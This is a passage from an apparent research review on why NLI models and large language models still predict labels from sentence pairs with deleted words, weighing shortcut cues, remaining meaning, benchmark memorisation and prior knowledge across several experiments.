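Some large language models can recover far more from damaged text than a human reader would expect. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of English passages with invented ones, so that *A boy walked into a store to buy some gum* became *A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill*. They had GPT-5.1 translate 150 such passages, averaging 557 tokens, back into ordinary English.

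A translation's score is the similarity between its vector and the original's, both produced by another model, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. Replacing every content word with *BLANK* also gave an average of 0.59. Replacing auxiliary verbs and prepositions too lowered it to 0.50, so function words help narrow down the meaning.

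Replacement leaves much more to work with than deletion does:

| What the damaged text still shows | Deletion | *BLANK* | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where words are missing, and how many | No | Yes | Yes |
| Their endings, such as *-ed* and *-s* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which of them were the same word | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters less for translating a long passage than it would for NLI. A reader can tell that *Not all glorps are snibs* contradicts *Every single glorp is a snib* without knowing what a glorp is. But deleting the nouns removes the evidence that the two sentences are about the same things.

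MNLI pairs are also shorter, at about 33 tokens, and the models had much more trouble with single sentences. In Lupyan and Yang's example, the original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture on a hillside. Given only that sentence in invented words, the model translated it as a woman pacing in a small room. With 225 content words of context, also in invented words, the mare became a young person playing, which is still wrong. Nouns were among the hardest words to recover, while verbs and adverbs were among the easiest.

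Even good translations often use the wrong word of the right kind. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, describe a new online post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. After they restored one word, *Netherlands*, OpenAI's o3 reproduced nearly the whole story, but with smoked beef instead of pork. That would be enough to judge the hypothesis that the couple bought meat, but not that they bought beef.

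People can also sometimes guess the meaning of unknown words from context. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story full of invented words. Of those who read it, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of the word that stood for *cricket*, compared with none of those who had not read the story.

Models do less well on other tests. *CxMP* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect to test whether language models capture the meaning of grammatical patterns. Scores dropped markedly for every pattern when invented words replaced the content words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can infer an invented word's meaning from the preceding context, but that they follow a restriction on word order only with familiar adjectives, not with invented ones.

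*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) comes closest to NLI. Each premise relates two invented words with a connective such as *because*, and the model has to judge whether a second statement follows from the premise or contradicts it. The surrounding words are real and the invented ones stay in place, so the task is much more orderly than reading a sentence pair that is missing its content words.

Skilled guessing probably doesn't explain BERT's score. In Lupyan and Yang's tests, only models that reason before answering did well, and models trained only on next-word prediction could not do the task at all. BERT-base is tiny by comparison, yet it kept 72% of its MNLI performance without nouns, while the four open large language models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests kept 47% to 70%. BERT was helped by fine-tuning on MNLI, but if guessing were the deciding factor, the larger models should still have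 done better.

It is harder to dismiss the simpler explanation that the remaining words still mean something. In the same study, the large language models kept 37% to 57% of their performance without nouns on new pairs written to avoid the best-known hypothesis cues. A model may also have learned the answer already. On a set of biomedical questions, several models kept 64% to 89% of their performance without the evidence passages.

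## Fourth explanation: memorised test items, and the 2026 experiments

A large language model's web training data may have included MNLI's test pairs and their labels. The model could then match a pair without its nouns to the original and output the memorised label. The remaining words, about three quarters of the tokens, would only need to identify the pair, even if they made no sense and contained no cue to the label.

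Memorisation can hardly explain the original finding. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which don't contain the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for MNLI, and it still kept 72% of its above-chance performance without nouns. Memorisation is harder to rule out for large language models, because they are trained on trillions of words from the web and few developers publish the text. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation or shortcuts better explain how these models perform on damaged sentence pairs.

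### The case for memorisation

MNLI has been public since 2017, and many people have copied it. The deletion experiments use its development set, whose public labels are in the same file as the sentence pairs.

Searches of training corpora have found a good deal of benchmark text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports exact copies of 14.2% of MNLI's test hypotheses and 15.2% of its premises in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Some of these matches are weak evidence that the test set itself was in C4, since a short hypothesis can occur on the web by coincidence and many premises come from published documents. The search found no labelled test sets that had entered C4 after someone posted them online.

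Code repositories are a more likely source of complete copies. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens that contains entire GLUE datasets and more than 90% of SNLI's test set, often because public projects on GitHub include the data files. It does not list MNLI among the datasets that are more than 90% present. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a stricter test, counting a pair only if both sentences occurred in the same document. By that test, 67 of 82 benchmarks were missing from all four corpora searched, though RTE was found.

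Outsiders can't search the training data of hosted models, which run only on a company's servers, so they test the models' behaviour instead. In the quiz that *MEGAVERSE* (2023) describes, a model reworded a test item three times and then had to pick out the original. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did this well enough on XNLI, a multilingual dataset modelled on MNLI, that the researchers called the dataset highly contaminated. But if the rewordings are clumsy, a model can spot the original without having memorised it. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) list reports of GLUE contamination in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of ANLI contamination in GPT-3. They warn that such reports are hard to compare because the methods differ so much.

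So it is quite plausible that large language models have seen MNLI. Whether this helps them with damaged pairs is a separate question.

### Eight language models beside the encoders

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave each model a premise and a hypothesis and asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. They ran four open models themselves and used hosted versions of the other four. The open models included the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), whose training data are public. They tested Grok 4.7, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, on only 400 items per task.

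The table shows accuracy on intact pairs, in per cent, and the retained share *R* after deletion. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI intact | *R* without nouns | *R* without verbs | ANLI intact | *R* without nouns | *R* without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 81 | 56.1 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 74 | 75.2 | 29 | 60 |
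| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 79 | 61.6 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 76 | 51.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 66 | 55.6 | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71 | 71.4 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 64 | 57.7 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 50 | 63.6 | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 60 | 77.9 | 38 | 68 |

When nouns were removed from the sentence pairs, the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The gap between the two datasets was much smaller when verbs were removed instead. Model size made little difference to these shares. OLMo 3 32B scored 10 points higher than the 7B version on intact ANLI pairs, but the two kept nearly the same share on MNLI without nouns. On RTE, the eight language models kept 17% to 48%, and most kept more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, which kept 19%.

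Grok 4.7 is an exception to this pattern. It did better on intact ANLI pairs than on intact MNLI pairs, and without the nouns it kept roughly as much on both (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but by their own figures Mistral Large 3 kept only about 1.6 times as much. With 400 pairs, sampling error could move Grok's 43% by about 13 points in either direction. The evidence that reasoning removes the contrast is therefore weak, although Grok's 38% on ANLI is the highest of any system.

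Grok labelled 98% of newly written pairs in MNLI's style correctly, so its low score on intact MNLI pairs may be due more to MNLI's labels than to the model. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI pairs where the largest Llama 3.1 model's answers counted as errors, and found some ambiguity in every pair.

### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Some of these models look much worse on damaged pairs when judged by raw accuracy. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52% for intact pairs. Its raw accuracy fell to about 42%, which would mean that it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance.

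A model that gives one answer nearly every time may still distinguish the pairs to some extent. It may assign entailment a higher probability for entailed pairs than for the others, but never high enough to overtake its favourite answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also calculated centred accuracy, which removes a constant preference for one answer. Let *s*ᵢ(*a*) be the log-probability that the model gives to answer *a* on pair *i*. The centred score subtracts the average for that answer over all *N* pairs with the same damage:

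centred score of *a* on pair *i* = *s*ᵢ(*a*) − (1/*N*) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*a*)

The answer with the highest centred score becomes the prediction. Here is an invented example for a model that favours "neutral":

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this pair | −1.2 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Average over all pairs without nouns | −2.5 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Centred score | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

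The raw prediction is neutral, because −0.5 is the highest of the three scores. But the model scores entailment much higher here than usual, so the centred prediction is entailment. The method doesn't use the correct labels. It suits datasets such as MNLI, in which the labels are about equally common. If some labels were more common than others, the method would also remove the model's justified preference for them.

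Centring raises DeepSeek's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%, so about a third of its apparent loss came from answer bias. Removing nouns lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 28.2 points before centring and 20.9 after. Muse Glimmer 30B was so biased that it gave one answer to 96% of the MNLI pairs and 99% of the RTE pairs.

Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do not return the probabilities needed for this correction, so their figures come from raw answers. Scoring GPT-4o the same way would lower its retained share from 56% to about 41%, so Mistral's 36%, the lowest share for MNLI, is probably too low. Among the systems with a centred score, the lowest share is 47%.

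### Traces of the test items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators to check whether the benchmarks had appeared in the models' training data. First, they had Qwen3.8-27B guess a masked content word that did not occur elsewhere in the pair. Second, they computed Min-K%++, which averages the normalised log-probabilities of the tokens a model rates least likely in each item. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer unlikely tokens, which brings the average closer to zero. Third, they searched OLMo's public pre-training data for 13-word sequences from the items.

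| Test set | Masked words guessed | Min-K%++, OLMo 3 32B | Premises found | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 29.0% | −1.88 | 21% | 18 of 448 |
| RTE | 32.4% | −1.49 | 24% | 3 of 25 |
| ANLI R1 | 34.0% | −1.07 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI R2 | 31.3% | −1.03 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI R3 | 26.6% | −1.49 | 34% | 3 of 228 |

ANLI's text is evidently more familiar to OLMo than MNLI's, but the models lost far more of their performance on ANLI. The text is probably more familiar because ANLI's first two rounds take their passages from Wikipedia. *GLaM* (2021) reports the same pattern for a different training corpus, which overlapped with 962 of 1,000 validation items from the first round and 596 of 1,200 from the third. Qwen's Min-K%++ scores, however, were about the same for MNLI and the first two rounds of ANLI.

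These figures show how much of the source text was in the training data, but much less about complete test items, because the search could check only hypotheses of at least 13 words. It excluded shorter ones because a sentence such as *The man is asleep* occurs in any large corpus. In the sample of 2,000 MNLI pairs, 448 hypotheses were long enough, so more than three quarters went unchecked.

### Whether familiar premises help

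If exposure helps a model recognise damaged pairs, pairs with familiar premises should lose less accuracy than the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with four open models and five kinds of damage on MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI, making 80 comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of them, and about four would be expected by chance. Pairs with familiar premises lost less accuracy in some of these seven comparisons and more in others. The average difference was under one point.

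This is good evidence that having read the premise before does not help a model. But remembering the premise alone would not reveal the label, because MNLI's writers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. A model would have to remember the hypothesis too, and the search found too few hypotheses for a reliable comparison, from 18 in MNLI down to 3 in the third round of ANLI.

For intact pairs, Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how much of each test item consisted of eight-word sequences from the training data. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped with the training data, but accuracy on the full test sets was no higher than on the items with little overlap. The larger model's result is stronger evidence, because the smaller model had not yet risen above chance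 on MNLI.

### Labelled pairs in OLMo 3's training data

The search for 13-word sequences also left out a part of OLMo 3's training that may matter more than stray copies of the test set. No index of the OLMo 3 data was available, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pre-training text of its predecessor, OLMo 2. OLMo 2 then went through a further stage, mid-training, on a separate mix of data, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*.

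OLMo 3 has such a stage too. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.0 billion tokens of Flan in a mid-training mix of about 100 billion. Flan is a collection of older datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), which also used Flan, lists MNLI, ANLI and RTE among the datasets in the collection. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers removed the training, validation and test items of their evaluation benchmarks from the Flan data for OLMo 2. This would have removed MNLI's pairs only if MNLI was one of those benchmarks.

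OLMo 3 was therefore probably trained on labelled MNLI pairs. Its scores are some further evidence of this. Both versions got about 89% on intact MNLI pairs with no examples in the prompt, whereas Madaan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models did poorly without any. The comparison is only suggestive because Madaan's group used different prompts, asking for the letter of an answer instead of the word.

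Training on MNLI's training pairs is different from memorising its test items. It would have let OLMo 3 learn the dataset's cues from labelled examples, much as BERT did. That may be why the two OLMo models kept the largest shares of any language model on MNLI without nouns, close to RoBERTa's 72%. That training also makes them poor examples of models that have never trained on the task, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat the language models that way when comparing them with RoBERTa.

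### Easy and hard pairs

The shortcut explanation predicts that easy pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, will lose less accuracy than hard ones as long as the cues survive. The noun-deletion results for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models fit this prediction, and so does the reversal when only nouns and verbs remain. The gap in the OLMo models was even larger after shuffling, when easy pairs lost 10.2 fewer points than hard pairs in the 32B version and 6.7 fewer in the 7B version.

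When the premise was missing altogether, the gap grew to 18.1 and 17.0 points. This result adds little, because easy pairs are by definition those a classifier can label without the premise.

The hosted models provide hardly any support on MNLI. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern when nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reliable gap only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 had none. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model, had a reliable gap only after verb deletion or shuffling. The hosted models' smaller samples make a modest effect harder to detect, but they don't explain GPT-4o's reversed result. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that these models may use cues their classifier misses, and that nobody can rule out memorisation without access to the training data. The effect is clearest in OLMo 3, the family most likely to have trained on MNLI.

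### New pairs that no model had seen

New test items avoid the problem of unknown training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026 and from the site's daily news pages since that date. They discarded any sentence that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's pre-training data. Two models outside the experiment, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, then wrote hypotheses for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models received the instructions given to MNLI's writers and some training pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

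Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label. The researchers kept only pairs where every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs, and 52 pairing sentences from two versions of the same article. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses correctly labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% of the cue-free pairs.

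Memorisation can't help with either style, so if it explained the high scores on damaged MNLI pairs, the models should do badly on both. If hypothesis cues explained the scores, the models should do better on the MNLI-style pairs. The table shows the retained shares. Grok 4.7 was not tested on the pairs with only nouns and verbs.

| Model | Without nouns, MNLI style | Without nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
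|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes *not*, *no* and *never*, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs.

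The high scores on unseen pairs are strong evidence against memorisation. With nouns removed, each model kept at least as large a share of its score on the MNLI-style pairs as on MNLI itself. The models may still have memorised some MNLI items, but they could reach scores like these without doing so.

The results are weaker evidence that hypothesis cues are the main reason for the scores. With nouns removed, the models kept an average of 61% on MNLI-style pairs and 48% on cue-free pairs. The difference is only about a fifth of what they kept on MNLI-style pairs. The rest must come from something both styles share, such as remaining meaning, matching words or cues that the instructions did not rule out.

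Cues do not explain most of the gap between the MNLI-style result and the ANLI one either. The models kept an average of 25% on ANLI, so writing new pairs without the known cues closed little more than a third of that gap. ANLI's long, fact-filled passages and adversarial hypotheses probably explain much of the rest.

The samples are also small, at about 150 pairs per style. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone can make a single model's two shares differ by up to 16 points. When the nouns are removed, only Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models show a larger difference. Every model leans the same way, which is reassuring, but they all answered the same pairs, so an unrepresentative set would affect all of them.

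Length is another possible explanation. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so they probably lose more nouns when nouns are removed and keep more words when everything except nouns and verbs is removed. That alone could produce both the difference and its reversal. Comparing hypotheses with the same number of nouns would help settle this.

Comparing the MNLI-style pairs with each other avoids the difference in style. When nouns were removed, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on the pairs that the MNLI classifier had labelled correctly than on the others, and the 95% interval excluded zero for seven of the eight models. Here the effect does appear in the hosted models, so they can evidently use such cues, although this doesn't explain why they showed so little sign of doing so on MNLI.

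The cues may be stronger than those in MNLI because models wrote the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4 and two other models. BERT then identified 86% to 96% of the labels from the hypotheses alone, compared with 72% for SNLI's human-written ones. GPT-4's contradictions were repetitive, and the phrase *swimming in a pool* occurred more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

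The MNLI classifier scored 65.5% on the new MNLI-style pairs and 54.3% on MNLI itself, which fits this finding. Its 41.9% on the cue-free pairs doesn't rule out other cues, because a classifier trained on MNLI can't detect new patterns in the writing of GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. But the tested models had no labelled examples of those patterns to learn from, so they could have used them only by sharing them or guessing them.

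The labels call for some caution because most pairs had one annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. The volunteers' labels matched the intended ones on 85.6% of the generated pairs. Discarding the mismatched pairs improved the labels but left a fairly easy set, on which the models scored 93% to 100% before any deletion.

### Questions that models can answer without the evidence

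A model may also still predict the right label when words are missing because it learned earlier in training whether the statement is true. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. They damaged or removed the passages but left the questions intact.

The models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor, so the researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no. Chance is 50%. The table shows the share of above-chance AUC that each model kept, with its MNLI figure in brackets. For MNLI, the first column covers items with the premise missing, and the other two cover items with damage to both sentences.

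| Model | Evidence removed | Nouns deleted | Only nouns and verbs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 (26) | 97 (72) | 95 (44) |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77 (51) | 94 (79) | 89 (47) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 (41) | 88 (78) | 83 (43) |
| GPT-4o | 89 (27) | 98 (60) | 92 (38) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 (29) | 98 (55) | 96 (40) |

Cues in the wording of the questions do not seem to explain the result. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5% on the three most recent test sets, slightly below the score from always choosing the more common answer. Memorisation of test items is also an unlikely explanation. On BioASQ's questions with short factual answers, models kept similar shares of their scores without evidence on older and newer questions, and some of the newer ones date from after the models' training. The best remaining explanation is that the models learned a lot of biomedicine in training.

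The comparison with MNLI is somewhat uneven, because the BioASQ questions kept all their words while the MNLI hypotheses lost some of theirs. The column with the evidence removed doesn't have this problem, since both the question and the hypothesis are intact there, and the contrast is still large.

Other experiments have found models relying on prior knowledge. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), models were more likely to predict entailment if they took the hypothesis to be true, even when the researchers had replaced the premise with a random one. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias comes from pre-training, whereas hypothesis-only cues come from the dataset. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models used to annotate text about public figures followed the text when it contradicted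 their prior knowledge. They relied on that knowledge when the text lacked the relevant evidence, as it does when content words are deleted.

Prior knowledge may also explain a result that fits the shortcut account badly. On that account, ANLI's hypotheses contain fewer cues, so models should keep less on ANLI than on MNLI when the premise is missing. In three of the six models tested, the opposite happened:

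| Premise removed | *R* on MNLI | *R* on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 37 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 17 | 32 |

Low scores on intact ANLI pairs inflate the ANLI shares of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B. They don't explain the result for GPT-4o, which scored about 14 points above chance from ANLI's hypotheses alone and about 12 from MNLI's. Many ANLI hypotheses make factual claims. An informed reader could reject the one about melee weapons, for example, without seeing the passage. GPT-4o also kept the most on BioASQ without evidence. One could check this explanation by removing the premises from new pairs about events after the models' training, since the models would have no facts about those events to recall.

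## Whether models use shortcuts when the sentences are intact

All four explanations concern pairs that have lost some of their words. The deletion results can't show that models label intact pairs in the same way. BERT might rely on words like *no* or *because* when the nouns are missing and still compare the two sentences properly when they are complete.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Suppose a person learns a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. If the teacher removes the context the task depends on, the person has to cheat to get the answers right, but if the teacher leaves it in, the person may still learn to do the task properly, even though cheating would have worked.

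One weakness of the analogy is that people usually know what a task is meant to be, whereas fine-tuning only reduces the error on the training pairs. If following a cue reduces that error sooner than comparing the sentences does, a model may well learn the cue first. The thought experiment therefore shows that a model could ignore the cues, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Changing the premise but not the hypothesis

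Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI, once with both sentences (91% accuracy) and once with the hypothesis alone (70%). They then looked for test pairs that were likely to contain cues, choosing those that had been labelled correctly by either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model, which uses only the words and short word sequences in the two sentences. One author rewrote the premises of 300 such pairs to change the correct label, without changing the hypotheses. The other labelled the new pairs without seeing the old or intended labels, and the two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

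One of the hypotheses is *A little girl is riding her ox in a desert.* In the original premise, the girl is *walking an ox* in *a lush green field*, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

A model that used only the hypothesis would have to give both versions the same label. Counting shared words would not help either, because six of the nine distinct words in the hypothesis occur in the original premise and six in the new one. To get both versions right, a model has to connect *Sahara* with *desert*, and being carried by an ox with riding it. These could still be fairly shallow word associations, but the model must at least use the premise.

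The table shows how RoBERTa did on the edited SNLI pairs, with 50 pairs in each row.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it was clearly using the premise. If it had relied only on cues in the hypotheses, it would have kept the original labels and scored close to zero. It got only 21 of 50 pairs (42%) right in the last row, although Srikanth and Rudinger write that its accuracy was consistently above 70%.

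They do not explain this exception. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail or a purpose, and a premise must support every addition to entail the hypothesis, so these may just be harder inferences. RoBERTa may also have learned to predict "neutral" from such additions regardless of the premise, which would be a shortcut used on an intact pair. Both explanations are consistent with the accuracy figures.

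The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited SNLI pairs, about half of what guessing would achieve, so individual words in the new premises evidently did not reveal the new labels. The score is low partly because the researchers had chosen many of the pairs because this model got the original label right.

Another 300 items came from a dataset for defeasible inference, in which a further sentence, the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise describes a concert whose audience sits in the dark, and the hypothesis is *The concert is being held at night.* The update *Blackout curtains cover the windows* weakens that hypothesis, because the curtains would explain the darkness. The same update strengthens the hypothesis that the concert is during the day. The cues are in the update, so Srikanth and Rudinger kept it fixed and rewrote the hypothesis. On the edited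 items, RoBERTa scored 75% to 76%, compared with 82% on the ordinary test set, and the bag-of-words model scored 24.3%.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that it is. Their results support this conclusion. Their title, which says that models can ignore context "but they don't", overstates the results, since RoBERTa still got about a quarter of the edited SNLI pairs wrong, compared with 9% of ordinary ones.

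### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Rewriting premises by hand limits a test to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the process by replacing each premise with one from a random other pair. If *The other men shuffled* becomes *The dog barked*, the premise no longer entails *The other men were shuffled around*, and the correct label is now neutral. They define attentiveness as the percentage of predictions that change, counting only pairs that the model originally labelled entailment or contradiction.

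The method assumes that randomly paired sentences are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 such pairs from each dataset, and the assumption held for every pair from MNLI, RTE and WANLI, a newer NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. On SNLI, "neutral" was right for only 70% of the pairs, because many captions mention a man or a woman and annotators assume that both sentences are about the same one, so the researchers left SNLI out.

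Here is the attentiveness of some of the models they fine-tuned, in per cent:

| Model | RTE | WANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.8 | 97.8 | 74.6 |
| BERT-large | 100.0 | 99.8 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.8 | 99.5 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100.0 | 99.6 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa-base | 97.0 | 99.5 | 78.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 100.0 | 99.4 | 68.6 |

Attentiveness on RTE was 97% to 100% for the ten fine-tuned models that clearly beat chance there. On MNLI it was only 46.9% to 81.8% across all twelve models, so they often kept their answer even when the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis. The lowest figure is from a model that had hardly learned MNLI, with an accuracy of 60.9%, and the next lowest is BERT-large's 64.3%.

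This fits the idea that reliance on shortcuts depends on the training data, since hypotheses reveal much more about the label in MNLI than in the other two datasets. The number of labels alone doesn't explain the difference, because WANLI has the same three labels as MNLI and models scored at least 97.8% on it. RTE may still be easier to pass because it has only two labels, so a model doesn't have to distinguish an unrelated premise from a contradictory one, a distinction that is sometimes debatable.

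Elazar and colleagues present their conclusion as more nuanced than that of Srikanth and Rudinger, whose study they summarize as finding no reliance on shortcuts. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. RoBERTa-base changed its answer for 73.4% of the swapped MNLI pairs and labelled 73% of the edited SNLI pairs correctly. The tests measure different things, so the similarity between these figures is partly luck, but in both tests most answers depended on the premise, and the model failed to respond properly in about a quarter of cases.

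A model doesn't have to ignore premises to do well on MNLI. Flan-T5-XL, trained on many tasks with instructions, scored 89.5% on MNLI without examples in the prompt and had an attentiveness of 98.9%. The large language models of 2026 also scored at least 93% on new intact pairs, including those written without the best-known cues. As the number of examples in GPT-3's prompt rose from none to nine, its MNLI accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark. It may also have answered "neutral" too often without examples, which would explain its high attentiveness and low accuracy in that setting.

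Elazar and colleagues then added swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data of another model, T5-large. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%, so the model did not need to rely on the hypothesis alone to reach that accuracy.

The researchers point out that a model could easily pass this test by answering "neutral" whenever the sentences share few words, because random sentences rarely share many. High attentiveness therefore shows that a model doesn't ignore the premise, but the model may still rely on the kind of crude matching that HANS tests for.

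### Removing the cue but keeping the label

The opposite edit removes a cue without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for ten patterns in MNLI. They used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs so that a pattern no longer applied, and a second language model to check that the relation between the sentences had not changed. They counted the tested model as using a pattern if the probability of the label associated with it reliably fell by more than 3 points.

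By this criterion, BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base used six. Reducing the overlap between the sentences lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 8 points, and changing a hypothesis that was much longer than its premise lowered the probability of neutral by 11 points. RoBERTa did not use three rarer patterns that combine words from both sentences, such as *there* or *is* in the premise and *no* in the hypothesis.

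This is more direct evidence of shortcuts on intact sentences than any deletion test, but the effects may be smaller than they look. The edits often removed several cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each figure as an upper limit. In an audit of 100 edited items, six no longer had the original label. If that rate held throughout, the probability a perfect reader gave to the original label would also have fallen by about 6 points. That is most of the effect for negation but less than half of the largest effect for overlap. But the edits can't have been the only cause, because RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points for the three patterns it did not use.

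The tenth pattern is *always*, *all* or *every* in the premise combined with *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis. It predicts contradiction more strongly than any of the others, yet neither model met the criterion. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model will not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because the test probably had too few pairs to detect an effect. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation.

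### Which words the predictions depend on

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction without changing the sentences. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, used a method called integrated gradients on a BERT-base model trained on MNLI. It scales the vectors that represent the words up from zero in small steps and records how strongly the probability of the correct label responds at each step:

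*g*(*x*) = *x* · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*f*((*k*/*m*) *x*) / ∂*x*

Here *x* stands for the vectors, *f* is the probability of the correct label, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*, which was 50. Each word's score is the size of its result.

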